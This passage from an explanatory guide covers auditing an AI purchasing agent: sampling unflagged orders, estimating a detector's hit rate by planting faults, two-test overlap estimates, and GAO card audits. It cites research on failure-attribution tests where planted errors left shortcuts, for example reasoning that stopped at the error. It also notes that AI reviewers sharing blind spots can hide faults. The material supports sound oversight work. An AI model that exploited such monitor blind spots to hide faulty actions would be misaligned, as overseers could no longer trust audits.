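| 300 | 1.0% | 117 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 35 | 250 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 12 | 750 |

An auditor who finds no faults in a sample of 300 unflagged orders can say that probably fewer than about 117 of the 11,741 unflagged orders are faulty, but not that none are. By the same formula, showing a rate below 0.1% would take 3,000 clean orders, but the formula treats the pool of orders as unlimited. Because 3,000 is a large part of 11,741, about 2,600 would be enough in practice. If the sample of 300 contained one faulty order, the upper limit would rise to about 1.6%, or 185 orders.

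The same formula applies when the auditor tests a correction. If the corrected agent passes replays of sixty different decisions, the auditor can conclude only that it probably fails less than about 5% of the time.

Random samples work much better for common faults. In about a quarter of the unflagged orders, the agent bought from the first supplier listed and paid too much. A random sample of 300 would contain about 75 of these orders, enough to estimate their share to within about five percentage points. But this works only if the reviewer compares each order with the rejected offers.

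Each sampled order needs a full check against the mandate, the trace and the outside documents, because repeating the detector's test would reveal nothing new. If some of the documents are missing, the auditor should record that and keep the order in the sample. Replacing such orders with better-documented ones would remove the cases most likely to be faulty.

### Sampling by value

Faults in large orders usually cost more, so an auditor may want larger orders to have a greater chance of selection. One way is to choose a dollar at random and examine the order that contains it. The three orders in the hash-chain example were $780 for cartridges, $310 for gloves and $1,200 for seals. The cartridges cover dollars 1 to 780, the gloves 781 to 1,090 and the seals 1,091 to 2,290. If the random number is 1,500, the auditor examines the order for seals.

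The manufacturer's unflagged orders are worth about $8.8 million, at an average of $750 each. Choosing one dollar in every $29,350 gives about 300 selections. An order for $750 has a 2.6% chance of selection, as before, while one for $4,500 has a 15% chance. If the five missed faults included the conveyor parts order that was split into purchases of $3,700 and $3,600, the chance of selecting at least one of the two would rise from 5% to about 23%.

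If none of the selected orders is faulty, the 95% upper limit is again about 1%, but now of the value, or $88,000. This assumes that no order can be wrong by more than its recorded price. An order that the log records at $10 instead of $10,000 will almost never be selected, and a purchase missing from the log cannot be selected. Sampling by value is therefore much better for finding overpayments than unrecorded spending.

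### Planting known faults

An auditor can measure the detection rate directly by planting faults in a copy of the records, as researchers do to test detectors. If the detector flags 40 of 50 planted faults, the measured rate is 80%, but with only 50 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%.

Dividing the number of real faults found by the detection rate gives an estimate of the total. For the manufacturer, that is 19 / 0.8, or about 24, with a range of 21 to 28. This suggests about five faults remain. The estimate is far more useful than a clean sample's upper limit of 117 and takes much less work.

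The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the planted faults resemble natural ones. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined tests in which AI systems had to find the step where an agent went wrong. A simple program that saw only the words of one step at a time found 65.7% of 108 planted errors but only 20.0% of 55 natural ones. GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the natural errors, finding 54.5% of them and 48.1% of the planted ones. Part of the simple program's gap arose because the planted and natural errors came from different kinds of task. Among agents doing similar work, its gap shrank from 45.7 percentage points to 12.5, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

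If the manufacturer's detector had the same weakness, the auditor would divide 19 by 0.657 and estimate 29 faulty orders. With a true detection rate of 20%, there would be 95.

Planting faults can also leave traces that make them easy to detect. In another test that Xu and Gao examined, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error in 310 of 311 runs. A program could find the error by locating the last step that contained any reasoning, without reading the reasoning itself. Planted purchase orders could have a similar flaw if they all lacked a goods-received note or all had timestamps that fell exactly on the minute.

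*CatchBench* (2026) sets conditions that guard against these problems. Each planted fault should match a documented kind of failure, and no method should be able to succeed just by recognising how the researchers planted it. The label should also be independent of the detector. The manufacturer can apply these conditions by copying real faults from earlier quarters, changing their details, and giving them complete supporting documents. It should report the detection rate for each type of fault, because an overall rate of 80% could mean that the audit caught 100% of split orders but only 60% of duplicates.

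The auditor can also plant faulty orders in the reviewers' queue to see how many they wrongly dismiss. These orders must stay in a test copy, where they can't trigger a payment, and the auditor must remove them before counting real faults.

### Estimating the total from two tests

If two tests look for the same faults, the overlap between their results gives another estimate. The manufacturer's rule tests found 20 faulty orders. Suppose a separate check of the decision traces finds 12, of which the rules had already found 10. The rules therefore caught 10 of the 12 faults that the trace check found, or 83%. If they caught the same share of all faults, their 20 finds are 83% of the total:

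total = 20 × 12 / 10 = 24

The two tests together found 22 different faulty orders, so about two remain undetected. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and a total of up to about 28 would also be plausible.

The method assumes that the two tests' misses are unrelated. The rules missed two duplicates outside their tolerances and both orders for conveyor parts. If the trace check missed these four too, the rules would already have caught all 12 faults it found. The estimate would be 20 × 12 / 12 = 20, and the auditor would conclude that no faults remained. AI reviewers with similar weaknesses could cause the same error.

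The estimate can also be too high. In Xu and Gao's data, the simple program and GPT-4.1 each found 82 of the 163 errors, and 36 of these were found by both. The formula gives 82 × 82 / 36, or about 187 errors, which is 15% too many. The program did better on planted errors and GPT-4.1 on natural ones, so their findings overlapped less than those of two independent tests would have.

An auditor should therefore choose two tests that use different evidence, such as the purchase log and supplier statements. Even then, both tests may be unable to detect certain faults, such as a promise to pay that appears in no record, and the formula does not count those faults.

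### Random samples and data searches in US government audits

GAO, the US Congress's audit office, has used both methods on government card purchases. GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017) covered more than 17 million small purchases, mostly up to $3,000 each, from the 2014 financial year. GAO drew a random sample of 300 purchases, 100 each from the Department of Defense, the VA and all the other agencies it covered combined. Separate samples let GAO report on the two largest buyers individually. For the government-wide results, it weighted each sampled purchase by the number of purchases it represented.

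For each purchase, GAO asked for a receipt, evidence of a request or advance approval, and evidence that an official had approved the charge afterwards. If an official approved a purchase only after GAO had asked for the documents, it failed the approval test. The results were:

| | Incomplete documents | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Government-wide | 22% | ±5 points |
| Department of Defense | 23% | ±8 points |
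| VA | 13% | ±7 points |

GAO judged five of the 300 purchases improper and estimated that about 2% of purchases government-wide were improper. One of the five was a $2 charge that an official had approved by mistake, and another was a split purchase. Two had no documents, so GAO could not determine whether they were fraudulent.

GAO also searched the data for suspicious purchases and examined 20 of them. None was improper. A charge at a doughnut shop was for food on the approved menu of a Coast Guard vessel. Two wigs were for a VA patient whose doctor had requested them. Two payments to one firm on the same day looked like a split purchase but were for maintenance on different homes.

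This does not show that searching is useless, because GAO examined only 20 purchases, chose some of them mainly to understand what they were, and did not design the search to measure the extent of misuse. But the searches alone would have given GAO no reason to report the missing documents, which were by far the most common problem.

The earlier audit, from 2008, shows that searches can add to what random samples find. From two random samples, GAO estimated that 41% of purchases over $50 and 48% of those over $2,500 lacked proper authorisation, proof that someone other than the buyer had received the goods, or both. Nextgov's *Agencies to employ card alerts* (2008) gives the size of the random samples as 192 transactions. GAO also searched the purchase data for prohibited sellers, split purchases, year-end spending and goods that are easy to steal. Together, the samples and searches uncovered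 cases such as a postmaster who paid for online dating with his government card.

The two audits tested different documents and covered different purchases, so the fall from 41% to 22% does not by itself show that controls improved. GAO said in both audits that it could not establish from its searches how much fraud there was.

### Figures to include in the audit report

An audit report should separate the faults it found from its estimate of the total. A dispute over a GAO audit of the Department of Homeland Security shows how easily the two are confused. According to Nextgov's *DHS disputes GAO card audit* (2006), GAO found that 45% of the sampled purchases lacked proper authorisation and 63% lacked evidence that the goods or services had arrived. The department replied that the misuse GAO cited made up only 0.14% of its card transactions. That figure matches the $600,000 of questionable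 purchases divided by the department's $435 million in card spending. It covers only the cases GAO found, so it is a minimum and doesn't contradict the sample results.

For the manufacturer's detector, and assuming a clean random sample, the report would state:

| Figure | Manufacturer's result |
|---|---|
| Orders covered | 12,000 logged, plus two that appeared only in payment records |
| Flags raised and reviewed | 259 of 259 |
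| Flags confirmed as violations | 19, for a precision of 7% |
| Cause of each violation | Number of orders by cause, with the correction and its test result |
| Detection rate | 40 of 50 planted faults, or 80% (range 67% to 89%), with a rate for each type |
| Random sample of unflagged orders | 300 of 11,741, none faulty |
| 95% upper limit from the sample | 1%, or about 117 orders |
| Estimated total of faulty orders | 24 (range 21 to 28), based on the planted faults |
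| Poor choices | About 3,000 overpriced orders, costing about $90,000, counted separately from violations |
| Orders the auditor could not fully test | Number and reason, such as a missing or cut-off trace |
| Review time | 65 hours for the flags and 75 for the sample |
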